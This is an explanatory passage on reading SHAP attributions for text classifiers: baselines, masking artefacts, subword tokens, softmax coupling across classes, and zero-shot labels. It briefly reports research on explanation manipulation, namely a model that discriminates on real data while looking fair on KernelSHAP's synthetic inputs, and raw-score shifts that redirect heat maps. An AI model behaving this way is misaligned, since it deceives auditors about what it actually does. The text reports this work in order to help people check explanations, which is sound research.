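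Dervovic and colleagues tested this difficulty on 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan. Participants saw the coefficients of two small models, an input and each model's output, and had to predict how the output would respond to a change in the input. One model was a logistic regression, and the other replaced its sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. With the straight-line model, participants were only slightly better at predicting the direction of the change, but their success rate at predicting its size was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). With the logistic model, the most common answer was "don't know".

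Participants got no information about the model types, so they could not know that one required a conversion from log-odds. People who know the formula and have a calculator might do much better. The study also tested coefficients rather than SHAP attributions. Still, readers of a SHAP plot often get no explanation of its units either, and these participants were specialists.

The straight-line model's coefficients are the logistic ones divided by 5.2, so 1.61 becomes 0.31, which is easy to read as 31 percentage points. But this model has a drawback too, because it turns every probability below about 7% into 0 and every probability above about 93% into 1. Dervovic and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on credit data. For a confident text classifier, the loss of detail could be serious. The second film review, with a probability of 0.982, would get exactly 1, and small edits to it would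 show no effect.

### Comparison with marginal effects

The standard way to express an input's effect in a logistic regression in percentage points is the marginal effect, which is the change in predicted probability when that input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2019), in *Marginal Effects*, point out that this effect is small when the probability is near 0 or 1 and largest near 0.5. It therefore depends on all the other inputs, even if the regression contains no interaction terms.

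A word's marginal effect in a text is how much the predicted probability falls when the word is deleted. In the logistic regression with two words worth 2 each, deleting either word from the full text lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88, so the marginal effect is 0.10. The attribution is 0.24 because it also counts what the word would add if the other were missing.

*Seldon's Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models*, a tutorial from a machine-learning software company, calculates marginal effects with the formula $\beta p(1-p)$. This is the slope of the curve at the current probability, which suits small changes in a continuous input but can be far off for a whole word. At a probability of 0.98, the formula gives about 0.04 for a coefficient of 2, less than half the actual change of 0.10.

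Since the marginal effect differs from case to case, researchers usually report its average over the dataset. Suppose "good" has Alice and Bob's coefficient of 1.61, and three reviews without the word have probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95. Adding "good" raises them by 0.26, 0.33 and 0.04, so the average marginal effect is 0.21. A probability attribution can't be read as the average change from adding a word to complete reviews, because most of the texts used to compute it are partly masked.

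*Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* (2018) generally recommends average marginal effects over odds ratios. It argues that an input has no single odds ratio, because the estimate depends on the data and on the model's other inputs. Log-odds attributions are similarly hard to compare across classifiers. If one classifier's log-odds are always twice another's, all its attributions are twice as large, even though both classifiers make the same decision about every text at a probability threshold of 0.5.

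Average marginal effects also have limits. Norton and colleagues warn that a change of one percentage point may be small if the starting risk is 80% but large if it is 2%, so researchers should report the starting risk with the effect. They also reject marginal effects from simple logistic models of case-control data, where researchers choose how many cases of each outcome to include. The same concern applies to a spam filter trained on equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages. Its marginal effects correctly describe the filter's outputs, but they would poorly estimate how much a word changes the chance of spam in an inbox where spam is rare.

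## What an absent word is replaced with

A regression coefficient on a category means little unless the reader knows which category the analyst left out. Suppose a rent model includes the district, and otherwise identical flats rent for 800 in the north, 1,100 in the centre and 700 in the south. Statisticians usually use dummy coding, which omits one district and gives each of the others a presence indicator. The coefficient on the south is −100 if they omit the north and −400 if they omit the centre. The predicted rents are the same either way, because the intercept changes too.

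A token's attribution depends on the baseline, which is what replaces the token when it is absent. For example, an additive sentiment model might add 0 for a mask symbol, 1 for "decent", 2 for "good" and 3.5 for "superb". The attribution of "good" is then +2 if the baseline is the mask symbol, +1 if it is "decent" and −1.5 if it is "superb". If the baseline is drawn at random from "decent" and "superb", with equal probability, the attribution is −0.25.

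In a classifier with interactions, changing one word's replacement can affect the attributions of other words, whereas changing the omitted district in a regression without interactions does not affect the coefficients of other inputs, such as floor area. For example, "good" had an attribution of +0.5 in "not good". Suppose "very" now replaces an absent "not", with the earlier invented scores of 3 for "very good" and 0 for "very" alone. Then "good" contributes 3 when "not" is absent and −1 when it is present, so its attribution doubles to +1, although its own replacement hasn't changed.

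### Five kinds of replacement

In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) studies a classifier's output for the review "plot is fun but confusing". The table shows what the review could become when "confusing" is absent, where MASK is the mask symbol.

| Replacement | Example | What the attribution of "confusing" compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Mask symbol | plot is fun but MASK | A symbol that the classifier may or may not treat as missing information |
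| Deletion | plot is fun but | A shorter text |
| Neutral word | plot is fun but ordinary | A word the analyst picked |
| Sampled words | plot is fun but bore | The average over words from other texts |
| Language-model infilling | plot is fun but brief | The average over words that suit this context |

Sampling replacements without regard to context gives an interventional value function, while infilling approximates a conditional one. With infilling, a word that its neighbours make predictable therefore gets little credit when it is deleted, even if the classifier relies on it.

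### "I like this movie."

A small test in SHAP's film-review notebook shows how much the replacement can matter. It removes "like this" from "I like this movie." in two ways. The first replaces each word with a mask symbol, and the second replaces both with a single "...".

| Text | Log-odds of positive | Probability of positive | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I like this movie. | 5.16 | 0.994 | |
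| I MASK MASK movie. | 0.60 | 0.646 | 4.56 |
| I ... movie. | 4.22 | 0.985 | 0.94 |

Replacing "like" and "this" with mask symbols lowers the classifier's output by 4.56, nearly five times the 0.94 drop when they are replaced with dots. Both numbers correctly describe how the classifier responds to that replacement. If the classifier were additive, the attributions of the two words would sum to the corresponding number in each case.

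The second version changes both the symbol and the number of symbols, so the test can't show which change matters. Neither shortened text contains any praise, so the 98.5% probability for "I ... movie." is odd. With this baseline, "like" would seem to contribute little, even though the point of the sentence is that the writer likes the film.

### Texts unlike the training data

In the regression on masked texts, a ten-token text gives 1,024 rows, and 1,023 of them have at least one token missing. If the training data contained no such texts, the slopes are estimated almost entirely from out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those used to train the classifier.

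*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the consequences with a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Each word's attribution is the classifier's output for the word minus its output for the mask symbol. The training data never contained that symbol, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings.

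The mask symbol serves as the omitted category of a regression, but it has no observations. A regression could not estimate a difference from such a category, but a neural network still returns a number. Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that both score "fine" at 0.4, but the first scores the mask symbol at 0 and the second scores it at 1. The attribution of "fine" is then +0.4 in the first and −0.6 in the second, although both classifiers give the word the same score.

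Hase and colleagues object to masking because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but with unfamiliar inputs it partly reflects the random seed. They reject the common complaint that one cannot tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the text looked strange. They argue that for a single trained model there is no ambiguity, since replacing the token caused the change.

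Researchers compared five kinds of replacement for removed tokens on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained each model ten times on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and ten times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens when testing each replacement, so differences in accuracy had to come from the replacement.

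The two best methods were the mask symbol and the attention mask, which leaves a token in place but stops the model from using it. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than the attention mask. For BERT on SST-2, replacing a token's internal representation with zeros was up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask symbol. Language-model infilling was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. A fluent replacement can reverse a review's meaning, so this last result may not mean that infilled texts are unusual inputs for the classifier.

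Training on masked texts helped far more than choosing the right replacement. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also proposes fine-tuning on masked texts. A team already using a classifier would have to replace it, though, and the attributions would describe the new classifier.

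### Masking in newer language models

Researchers still disagree about using a mask symbol to replace an absent word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask symbol and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artefacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims only that the symbol is a meaningful baseline for its own model, whose training included many masked tokens. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no such trained baseline, and padding symbols and zeros are also out of distribution for them.

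The narrower claim is more convincing, because a symbol can only stand for missing information if the model has learned to treat it that way. Even having learned this may not be enough for a classifier. BERT learned to fill in masked words before Hase and colleagues trained it to classify, yet further training on masked texts improved it greatly.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure whether masking pushes predictions towards particular classes. They compare how often a model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs. In their text experiments, they gave medical exam questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from 2024, and replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The skew in predictions varied with the share of words replaced.

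Suppose the skew from masking depends only on how many tokens are masked, and masking all 20 tokens of a text lowers the score by 2 more than losing the words' own effects would. Because Shapley values are linear and symmetric, each token's attribution rises by 2/20 = 0.1. The ranking within the text stays the same, but a word with a true attribution of −0.05 now gets +0.05 and appears to raise the score. If the skew also depends on which words remain, it can change the ranking.

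Sridhar and colleagues correct the skew with a linear adjustment to the model's raw class scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. This takes much less computation than retraining. However, their evidence that the adjustment improves SHAP explanations comes from brain scans rather than text. A change in class frequencies is also not always an artefact, since a good classifier might predict the most common class when almost every word is missing.

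Unfamiliar inputs also make deliberate deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the attributions make the model look fair.

### Deletion, grammar and word order

Deletion avoids artificial symbols, but it can change the sentence's meaning. Deleting "long but" from "It is not long but good" leaves "It is not good". If the original scores 2 and the shortened version scores −1.5, adding the two words raises the score by 3.5 because they separate "not" from "good", even though neither word is praise.

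Language models may split "50" into two tokens, in which case removing only the "5" turns "Age: 50" into "Age: 0". To avoid this, *TabSHAP* (2026) deletes the whole entry, including the label "Age".

Deleting a token also moves every later token to an earlier position, and language models use positions to process word order. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by hiding tokens with the attention mask, so the remaining tokens keep their positions.

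Grammar can affect a classifier's output. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It rates "It 's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and lowers the score, so almost every word seems to contribute to the positive rating. In a negative review, deletions would change nothing, so no word would seem to matter.

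### Infilled and sampled words

Harbecke and Alt instead used a language model to generate replacements and averaged the classifier's outputs over them. They replaced one word at a time, so their scores resemble deletion effects rather than Shapley values.

Infilling gave quite different word scores from deletion or replacement with an unknown-word symbol. On SST-2, its scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with the deletion scores and 0.47 with the unknown-word scores. On sentence pairs from MNLI, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.58. On CoLA, where the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, they were only 0.25 and 0.21. The choice of replacement therefore matters, but these correlations don't show which replacement is best.

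In one of their examples, the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the word "forced" matters only with infilling. The language model sometimes fills in "warm" or "beautiful" instead, and the classifier then rates the review as positive. Deleting "forced" leaves the review negative. The infilling score therefore measures how much worse "forced" is than the alternatives, some of which are praise.

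*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) notes that when a language model fills in a removed word, the surrounding words restrict what it can propose, and the replacement must have a fixed number of tokens. Harbecke and Alt also warn that errors could grow when SHAP removes many words at once. For the empty coalition, where every word is removed, the language model would have to write the entire text.

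Lu shows how a replacement's own meaning affects the attribution. The classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a 0.51 probability, so "plot" contributes −0.48 towards a negative rating when "practice" is the replacement. This is the correct difference between the two words, just as −400 is the correct difference between the south and the centre. Lu regards such contributions as misleading, however, because "plot" ranks second among the words that support the negative rating in the ranking Lu treats as correct.

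Lu's remedy gives less weight to replacements that already make the classifier confident. In tests on five datasets with BERT, this improved the word rankings for both sampled and infilled replacements. But the algorithm applies the weight only to the output with the replacement. If the outputs with the original word and the replacement are both 0.8 and the weight is 0.5, the word's contribution is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, even though replacing it does not change the output. The results may rank words well, but they are no longer differences in the output, so the coefficient reading does not apply to them.

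The tests used to compare baselines also rely on a baseline. Lu, for example, checked the rankings by replacing words with padding symbols. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the baseline used in such tests strongly affects which attribution method scores best.

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six baselines on five tabular datasets, using KernelSHAP and three other methods. They substituted random noise for the features with the largest attributions and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. No baseline was best everywhere. Averages and constants generally did well, while values drawn uniformly from each feature's range often did little better than a random baseline. One dataset described emails, but through 57 numerical features rather than their full text, so the study offers little guidance on mask symbols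 or replacement words.

### Words made of several tokens

Language models often split a word into pieces. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* shows "Krusty Krab" split into "Kr", "usty", "Kr" and "ab". Attributions for these pieces have no obvious meaning, so many users combine them. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), for example, sums the attributions of a word's pieces.

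Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, describe two ways to get an attribution for a larger unit: adding up the attributions of its tokens, or treating the whole unit as one player. Interactions can make the results differ. Suppose a tokenizer splits "disappointing" into "dis" and "appointing", and a classifier gives "not disappointing" these invented scores:

- "disappointing" alone scores −3, but either piece alone scores 0.
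- "not" scores −0.5, alone or with one piece.
- "not disappointing" scores +1.

The joint term of the two pieces is −3, and the joint term of all three tokens is 4.5. If "dis" and "appointing" are separate players, their attributions sum to 0, because together they receive all of the −3 and two thirds of the 4.5. If "disappointing" is a single player, it receives −3 plus half of 4.5, or −0.75, and the attribution of "not" rises from +1 to +1.75. Whether "disappointing" looks neutral or unfavourable depends on whether one sums the attributions of its pieces or treats the word as a single player.

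To answer a question about a word, it is better to mask all its pieces together, because nobody would edit a text by removing "dis" alone. Zafar and colleagues used whole sentences as units. In their experiments, sentence attributions varied less between repeated runs of SHAP than token attributions did, although a sentence attribution can't show which word was responsible.

### A neutral sentence chosen by hand

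For the sentence about strong quarterly earnings, Chen and Guo use the baseline "The company reported financial statement for this year." FinBERT scores this baseline at −0.04, close to neutral, so the attributions account for almost the whole difference between a neutral report and a very positive one. The comparison is also easy to explain to a financial analyst, and most of the partly replaced texts read more like ordinary financial prose than a row of mask symbols does.

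The main objection is that the attributions depend partly on the analyst's choice of replacement. Chen and Guo leave "The company reported" unchanged in the baseline, so the phrase gets zero attribution however the classifier uses it. Replacing "earnings" with "losses" instead of "financial statement" would probably give "earnings" a larger attribution. Choosing a baseline with a near-neutral score doesn't remove this dependence, because many sentences score close to zero and each can give different attributions.

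Handwritten baselines can also change from one example to the next. Chen and Guo replace "earnings" with "item" in the Tesla sentence but with "financial statement" in the Amazon sentence. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two attributions for "earnings", 0.04 and 0.36. The Amazon baseline is also slightly ungrammatical because it lacks an article before "financial statement".

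A hand-chosen baseline is still reasonable when the question names a specific alternative, such as how "strong earnings" compares with "stable earnings". For a general claim about a word's importance, analysts could choose several plausible replacements before seeing any attributions and repeat the calculation with each. If the attribution for "earnings" varies from 0.03 to 0.40 depending on the neutral noun that replaces it, that range is more useful to readers than any single value.

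### Texts with different base values

A text's attributions are added to its base value, which can differ between texts. In SHAP's notebook, the base values of the two film reviews are −0.253 and −0.156 in log-odds. The masking method uses one symbol per token, so a longer review contains more symbols when fully masked, and the classifier's output for it can be different.

The gap of 0.10 is small next to attributions above 1, but other gaps may be larger. Suppose two reviews of equal length both have log-odds of 2, but the first has a base value of −1 and the second +1. The attributions must sum to 3 in the first and 1 in the second, so the average word looks three times as strong in the first. Comparing words across these reviews is like comparing a district coefficient from a regression that omits the north with one from a regression that omits the centre.

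Deletion gives every text the same base value, because the empty text is always the same. That removes one obstacle to comparing texts.

### What a report must state

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers do not state which baseline they used, or present their attributions as the only correct ones. Otherwise, different baselines simply correspond to different questions. In July 2026 they proposed a ten-item reporting checklist, which they describe as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Their two worked examples are a credit-risk model and an image classifier. For a text classifier, the items could look like this:

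| Item | What to state for a text classifier |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The classifier, its training data, the class explained, and whether the output is a raw class score, a probability or log-odds |
| 2. Features and display | Tokens, words or sentences; how pieces were combined; any rounding, grouping or averaging |
| 3. Baseline | The exact symbol, wording or source of sampled words |
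| 4. Value function | A single replacement, or an interventional or conditional average |
| 5. Coalitions | How the software chose the masked texts, including any hierarchy of spans |
| 6. Properties | Whether the attributions add up, and whether they are Shapley or Owen values |
| 7. Approximation | Number of classifier runs, random seeds and variation between runs |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomized |
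| 9. Evidence | At least one test of whether the attributions match the model's behaviour, and one of their stability |
| 10. Known problems | For example, unfamiliar masked texts or strong interactions |

Items 1 to 4 matter most for reading attributions as coefficients, because they define the units and the comparison. Printing the base value and one partly masked text would also help readers see what the classifier received.

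Under the checklist, researchers must name their baseline but need not try another. A report on "I like this movie." could therefore satisfy all ten items using only mask symbols, without showing that the effect of removing "like this" falls from 4.56 to 0.94 with a different replacement. Repeating the calculation with a second replacement would reveal this difference.

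## Why the attributions for one class depend on the other classes

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the classes, so a word that makes one class more probable must make at least one other class less probable. A word's attribution for one class therefore also reflects its effect on the other classes.

### Attributions sum to zero across classes

Let $v_k(S)$ be the probability of class $k$ when only the tokens in coalition $S$ are present, and $\phi_i(v_k)$ the attribution of token $i$ for that class. The proof takes two lines and uses only the linearity and dummy properties:

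$$\sum_k \phi_i(v_k) = \phi_i\Big(\sum_k v_k\Big) \quad \text{by linearity}$$

$$\sum_k v_k(S) = 1 \text{ for every } S, \text{ so } \phi_i\Big(\sum_k v_k\Big) = 0 \quad \text{by the dummy property}$$

This holds for any baseline, because a softmax classifier's probabilities sum to one even on a text full of mask symbols. It also holds for the Owen values that SHAP's text explainer computes, since they share the two properties.

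With two classes, a token's attributions are equal and opposite, so a plot for the second class adds no information. With more classes, a positive attribution for one class can be offset by negative attributions split among the others in many proportions.

SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example* explains a BERT classifier with six emotions. For the text "i didnt feel humiliated", it gives these attributions in probability:

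| | Sadness | Joy | Anger | Surprise | Fear | Love | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.132 | 0.223 | 0.279 | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0.107 | 1 |
| "i" | +0.003 | −0.009 | +0.015 | −0.003 | +0.001 | −0.008 | −0.001 |
| "didn" | +0.009 | −0.004 | +0.028 | −0.023 | +0.004 | −0.014 | 0 |
| "t" | +0.001 | +0.008 | +0.008 | −0.021 | +0.010 | −0.007 | −0.001 |
| "feel" | −0.004 | +0.178 | −0.130 | −0.021 | −0.022 | −0.001 | 0 |
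| "humiliated" | +0.855 | −0.395 | −0.199 | −0.105 | −0.080 | −0.076 | 0 |
| Output | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

Each token's attributions sum to zero across the classes, apart from rounding. The classifier gives sadness a probability close to 1 even though the writer denies feeling humiliated, and the two tokens in "didnt" add only 0.010 to that probability.

The zero sum is also a useful check on published numbers. For another text, which the classifier rates as angry, SHAP's six-class plot gives "wrong" +0.169 for anger, but a later plot of anger alone gives it +0.118. The word's six attributions sum to −0.001 with the first value and −0.052 with the second. The example does not explain the discrepancy, and the efficiency property would not reveal it, because the anger attributions have the same total in both plots.

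### Why −0.199 is not evidence against anger

The classifier gives sadness a probability of 0.996, which leaves less than 0.004 for the other five emotions together. Anger therefore had to fall from 0.279 to almost nothing, whether or not the classifier associates "humiliated" with anger. If the word's attribution of −0.199 for anger were a regression coefficient, it would mean that "humiliated" counts against anger, which would be surprising because humiliation often makes people angry.

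For example, suppose a text has only one word and the base values are the same as above. The word raises the raw score for sadness by 8 and the raw score for anger by 1, and leaves the other scores unchanged. Because there is only one token, each class's attribution is the change in that class's probability.

| Class | Change in raw score | Probability when masked | Probability with the word | Attribution |
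|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +8 | 0.132 | 0.997 | +0.865 |
| Anger | +1 | 0.279 | 0.002 | −0.277 |
| Joy | 0 | 0.223 | 0.001 | −0.222 |
| Surprise | 0 | 0.172 | 0.000 | −0.172 |
| Love | 0 | 0.107 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Fear | 0 | 0.088 | 0.000 | −0.088 |

The word raises anger relative to joy, surprise, love and fear, yet anger gets a large negative attribution because sadness gains far more. Whether a word is evidence against a class depends on which other class it is compared with, and comparing two classes requires their log-ratio.

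Regression with several classes has the same complication. In a multinomial logistic regression, which applies softmax to one linear score per class, the slope of class $k$'s probability with respect to an input is

$$p_k\Big(\beta_k - \sum_j p_j\beta_j\Big)$$

where $\beta_k$ is the input's coefficient for class $k$. The probability rises only if the coefficient is above the average coefficient, weighted by the classes' current probabilities. In the invented example, that average starts at 0.132 × 8 + 0.279 × 1 = 1.33. Anger's coefficient of 1 is below it, so the initial slope is 0.279 × (1 − 1.33) = −0.09. Seldon's tutorial instead applies the two-class formula $\beta p(1-p)$ to a model with three classes of wine. For anger, that formula would give +0.20, which has the wrong sign.

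### The masked text is not neutral

For a fully masked text, the classifier gives anger a probability of 0.279 and joy 0.223, but fear only 0.088. A neutral baseline would give each of the six emotions 0.167. These probabilities also depend on which text is masked. When the text that the classifier rates as angry is masked, the most probable emotion is joy, at 0.282.

The base values largely determine the size of the negative attributions. In "i didnt feel humiliated", every emotion except sadness ends with a probability close to zero, so its attributions must add up to roughly minus its base value. They total −0.278 for anger and −0.087 for fear. "Humiliated" therefore seems two and a half times as strong against anger as against fear (−0.199 and −0.080), mostly because anger started with a higher probability. In log-odds, the two attributions are nearly equal, at −4.18 for anger and −4.30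 for fear.

Joy's attribution of −0.395 is larger in magnitude than its base value. This is possible because "feel" raises the probability of joy in some of the partly masked texts, so adding "humiliated" to those texts can lower it by more than the base value. But adding −0.395 to joy's base value gives −0.172, which cannot be a probability. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, raise this as a general objection to explaining each class separately. Adding all the attributions to the base values gives a valid set of probabilities, but adding only some of them need not.

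### Log-odds of one class against the rest

SHAP has an option, off by default, for explaining classifiers in log-odds. The relevant line of code, which appears in an error report in the Hugging Face forum thread *SHAP Implementation In BERT*, applies $\log(p/(1-p))$ to each class's probability separately. SHAP's *Multi-Input Text Explanation* applies softmax to the raw class scores of a three-class classifier, then applies the same formula to each probability.

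This conversion does not remove the other classes. Dividing $p_k$ by $1-p_k$ cancels the softmax denominator and leaves

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \neq k} e^{z_j}}$$

so the log-odds of class $k$ are

$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k - \log\sum_{j \neq k} e^{z_j}$$

With two classes, the log-odds of one class are its raw score minus the other's. With more classes, the subtracted term combines the raw scores of all the other classes and depends mostly on the highest ones. In the invented example, anger's log-odds fall by 5.3 even though its own raw score rises by 1, because sadness's raw score rises by 8.

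The comparison group also changes as tokens are unmasked. Sadness makes up 18% of the probability not assigned to anger when the emotion text is fully masked, and more than 99% when the text is complete. Anger's log-odds therefore compare anger with a mixture of emotions at the start and almost entirely with sadness at the end. In a regression with an omitted category, the comparison category stays the same.

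Seldon's tutorial leaves out the second term and equates the log-odds of each wine class with that class's linear score. It then compares KernelSHAP's log-odds estimates with $\beta(x - E[x])$, the formula for the linear score's attributions. The two rankings place flavanoids and alcohol in different orders. Seldon treats the formula as the exact answer, but part of the difference may arise because the two calculations explain different outputs.

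Attributions in log-odds generally do not sum to zero across three or more classes. "Humiliated" gets +6.90 for sadness and between −4.18 and −6.74 for each of the other five emotions, so its attributions across all six sum to about −18.2. The sum is so negative because the rise in the probability of sadness counts once as a gain for sadness and again as a loss for every other class. With more emotions, the sum would include more of these losses.

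Six of the 30 attributions for this text have different signs on the two scales:

| Token and class | Attribution in probability | Attribution in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| "feel" for sadness | −0.004 | +0.201 |
| "didn" for joy | −0.004 | +0.098 |
| "didn" for anger | +0.028 | −0.138 |
| "i" for anger | +0.015 | −0.050 |
| "t" for anger | +0.008 | −0.151 |
| "i" for fear | +0.001 | −0.278 |

All five tokens have negative attributions for anger in log-odds, but three of them have positive attributions in probability. As with a single output, the signs can differ when a token raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. Approximation error is a less likely cause here than in the long film reviews, because a five-token text needs few classifier runs.

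Log-odds attributions can't be added one token at a time and still give a valid set of probabilities at each step. Adding only the attributions of "feel" to the six base values and converting the results back gives probabilities that sum to 0.85 instead of 1. Noé and colleagues call such intermediate results incoherent and replace each token's six attributions with a single one, built from the ratios between the classes' probabilities.

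### Raw class scores are not unique

Explaining the raw class score $z_k$ seems to avoid the dependence on the other classes, since the formula for $z_k$ contains no other class's score. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the raw score for image classifiers and keeps the target class fixed for all coalitions.

The difficulty is that a classifier's predictions do not determine its raw scores. Add the same quantity $g$ to every class's score, where $g$ may be any function of the text:

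$$\frac{e^{z_k + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}e^{z_k}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the text to every class's score leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged. But because SHAP attributions are linear in the score, it changes token $i$'s attribution for each class by $\phi_i(g)$, which can be any number. Choosing $g = -z_k$, where $z_k$ is the original score of class $k$, makes that class's score zero on all texts, so every token's attribution for that class is also zero.

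Statisticians know this problem from multinomial regression. Adding the same number to an input's coefficient for every class leaves the predictions unchanged, so the coefficients have no unique values until the analyst adds a convention. A common one is to choose a reference class and set its coefficients to zero. Another makes each input's coefficients sum to zero across the classes. For the invented word, three equivalent versions are:

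| Convention | Sadness | Anger | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | +8 | +1 | 0 |
| Sadness as the reference class | 0 | −7 | −8 |
| Coefficients sum to zero | +6.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

All three versions predict the same probabilities, so nobody could tell from the predictions whether anger's "true" coefficient is +1, −7 or −0.5. A neural classifier trained without a reference class ends up with one of many equivalent versions.

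Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an image classifier, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They took the network's internal activity for the top-left corner of the image, multiplied it by 10 and added it to every class's raw score. They made heat maps with Grad-CAM, a method based on the model's slopes. The heat maps for raw scores now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog, while those for probabilities did not change.

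Someone with access to a shared model could make this alteration deliberately, and it would be hard to notice because the predictions stay the same. Lerma and Lucas add that a similar shift could arise by accident. Training adjusts a network to improve its probabilities, which the shift doesn't affect, so it may leave the shift in place. Lerma and Lucas used Grad-CAM rather than SHAP, but the same result holds for Shapley values because they are linear in the model's output.

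Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual raw scores are "meaningless on their own". They hypothesize that explanations based on raw scores still often look sensible in ordinary networks because a raw score partly measures how typical an input is of its class, in addition to helping the network choose between classes. In their experiments on images, training networks to make the scores better measures of typicality also made the explanations clearer. If so, a raw-score attribution for anger might show that a word is typical of angry texts without showing whether it makes the classifier choose anger over sadness.

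Srinivas and Fleuret recommend using probabilities or accuracy, not only raw scores, to test how deleting pixels affects a classifier. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also supports explaining the softmax output for images because it is more closely connected to the actual prediction.

Probabilities and log-odds are better defined than raw scores, but neither they nor any other scale can describe one class independently of the others. The probabilities determine only the differences between the classes' raw scores, so any number derived from the predictions must compare a class with at least one other.

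### When the user chooses the labels

In a zero-shot classifier, the competing classes can change with each input because the user supplies the labels along with the text. Many of these classifiers turn each label into a sentence such as "This example is about art", score how well the text supports that sentence, and apply softmax to the scores.

In the Hugging Face thread *Different results than Inference API*, a user complains that "i like eating cheese" gets a score of 0.64 for "art" when the only other label is "war". Another user replies that this is normal. The two probabilities must sum to one, even if neither label fits.

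Suppose the classifier gives every label the same score when the text is fully masked. If "art" and "war" are the only labels, unmasking the text raises art's probability from 0.50 to 0.64, so its attributions sum to +0.14. If we add the label "food", with a raw score 5 higher than that of "war" with the full text, art's probability instead falls from 0.33 to 0.01, and its attributions sum to −0.32. The words now count against art overall, even though the text and the raw scores for art and war are the same.

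*Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) studies a Russian-language classifier that scores each label separately before applying softmax, so removing a label rescales the other labels' probabilities but does not change their raw scores. In models that read all the labels together, the raw scores may also depend on which labels are included, and possibly on their order.

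The wording of the labels also matters. Beskorovainyi gave the classifier 1,000 questions, each with five possible labels. The newer version chose correctly 96% of the time when the labels were English keywords it had seen in training, but only 27% when they were opaque letter codes. In another Hugging Face thread, *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a user scored a text about bagels and cream cheese separately for several labels and got 0.60 for "food & drink", 0.18 for "Food & Drink" and 0.01 for "Foods & Drinks". A report on a zero-shot classifier should therefore list the exact labels next to the attributions.

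Even when a classifier's labels are fixed, someone chose them, and a different choice could have changed the attributions. The emotion classifier has no label for shame or embarrassment. If it had one, much of the +0.855 that "humiliated" gets for sadness might have gone to that label instead.

### Labels that do not compete

In multi-label classification, a text can have several labels at once, such as anger and sadness. These classifiers usually apply the sigmoid to each raw score separately. The probabilities need not sum to one, so a token's attributions need not sum to zero across labels. The log-odds of label $k$ equal $z_k$, so the predictions determine the raw scores, and adding $g$ to every score would change the probabilities. A log-odds attribution for anger therefore describes anger alone, although it can still depend on the baseline and the other words.

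Suppose a word raises the raw scores of both anger and sadness from 0 to 3. With separate sigmoids, each probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95, so the word's attribution is +0.45 for both labels. With softmax over the same two scores, both probabilities stay at 0.50 and the word's attribution is zero for both. Hugging Face's text classification software applies softmax by default if the model has several labels and a sigmoid if it has one, according to its *Transformers documentation*, but users can override this. Anyone explaining a multi-label classifier should check which function the software applied.

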